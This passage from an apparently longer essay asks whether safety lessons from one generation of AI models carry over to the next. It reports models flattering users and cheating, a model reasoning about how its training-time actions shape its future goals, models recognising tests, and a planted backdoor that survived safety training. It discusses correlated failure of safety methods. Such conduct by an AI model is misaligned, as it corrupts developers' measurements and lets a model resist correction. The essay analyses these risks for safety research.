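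OpenAI avoided much of this difficulty by comparing test results with real use. It built tests from failures it had observed after release and found that models that improved on these tests also behaved more safely with real users. It traced one failure to models forgetting their instructions during long tasks, and a model it trained to remember them stayed aligned for longer. This is the best evidence here that a lesson from one model can help with the next, because OpenAI identified a cause, addressed it and saw the expected result. However, the evidence comes from the company that sells the models, and it concerns failures already seen in models of roughly similar ability.

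Other failures have lasted. OpenAI's models still flatter users, though less than in April 2025. The newest models cheat much less than earlier ones, but Thaman's results on harder tasks suggest that an improvement at one level of difficulty may not carry over to the next.

A finding from October 2026 is harder to compare with anything in engineering. The safety lab Apollo Research reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions during training will affect later models. The model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warns that a model could use the same reasoning to protect bad goals.

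A model that recognises tests makes the developers' measurements unreliable. One that adjusts its behaviour during training could also interfere with attempts to fix it, since developers would be rewarding good behaviour that the model produced to avoid being changed. Christiano granted in 2022 that sufficiently capable systems might do this. GLM-5.3 reasons this way only occasionally, and thinking about the effects of training falls far short of controlling them. But people can still read its reasoning when it does, which is the sort of early warning that Christiano and Marks hoped for.

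### When the safeguards fail together

Developers might not need any single lesson to carry over perfectly if they use several safety methods at once. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten methods that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if they all fail in the same conditions. In that second case, using ten methods is no safer than using one.

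Even a small overlap matters a great deal, as with the nuclear engineers' common-cause failures. If a condition that defeats all ten methods occurs one time in a hundred, they fail together about 1 percent of the time, however independent their other failures are.

Dung and Mai asked which of seven general conditions might cause each of seven AI safety methods to fail. The methods include training on human ratings, training on another AI model's ratings, having two models argue in front of a human judge, and altering a model's internal activity. The conditions include companies refusing to accept the drawbacks of safety, such as worse model performance, and an extreme or sudden jump in capabilities. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that the methods share many weaknesses, though some differ usefully from the rest.

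Their analysis is theoretical, so it can't show how large the overlap is. They mention a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues planted a hidden trigger, or "backdoor", that made a model misbehave. Three standard training methods used together failed to remove it.

The jump in capabilities is the most worrying of these conditions because lessons from weaker models are least likely to carry over after such a jump. If several safety methods stop working at the same level of ability, developers could lose them all during the single attempt Yudkowsky describes. Dung and Mai recommend more research on methods with unusual weaknesses, even if they are less reliable on their own, and keeping some methods in reserve. They left out monitoring and safety evaluations but think these are different enough to be promising additions.

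Identical copies create a similar risk. The Comets shared a design but varied widely in how long they lasted, so the weakest failed while the airline could still ground the others. If thousands of copies of a model meet the same unfamiliar situation on the same day, none may fail early enough to warn about the rest. Testing a thousand copies is also not equivalent to testing a thousand different models. But once developers find a fault in one copy, they know that all the others have it, which no airline could assume about its aircraft.

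### Results that would change minds

A successful prediction would be stronger evidence than another successful repair. Developers could measure something in a small model, publish the failure rate they expect in a much larger one before training it, and compare that with the rate in real use. If the predictions held for several generations, including some with large jumps in ability, developers would have something like K for AI. That ought to make Yudkowsky less confident that the gap between safe tests and the real attempt is too wide to cross, though he could still reply that none of those models was able to kill everyone.

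If a fault that had vanished in tests returned in a stronger model after release, people who expect to learn from failures as they come would have reason to worry. Researchers can look for this problem now by trying to find and turn down the model's activity that goes with recognising a test, much as OpenAI's team turned down the "toxic persona" feature, and then running the test again. If Opus 5.5 started delivering harmful code, much of its apparent improvement would have depended on recognising the test. If it still refused, the case for transfer would be stronger, provided the researchers had turned down the right activity.

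Researchers who want to find failure mechanisms before an accident need a mechanism that also explains failures outside the experiment that revealed it. They could test whether a mechanism found in a model trained to misbehave also explains an unplanned failure, such as Mythos 5's one-sided reasoning about its target. If it did, and also held in the next model, they could claim to have learned something before an accident. But if each new generation failed by a different mechanism, lessons from one would not carry over to the next.
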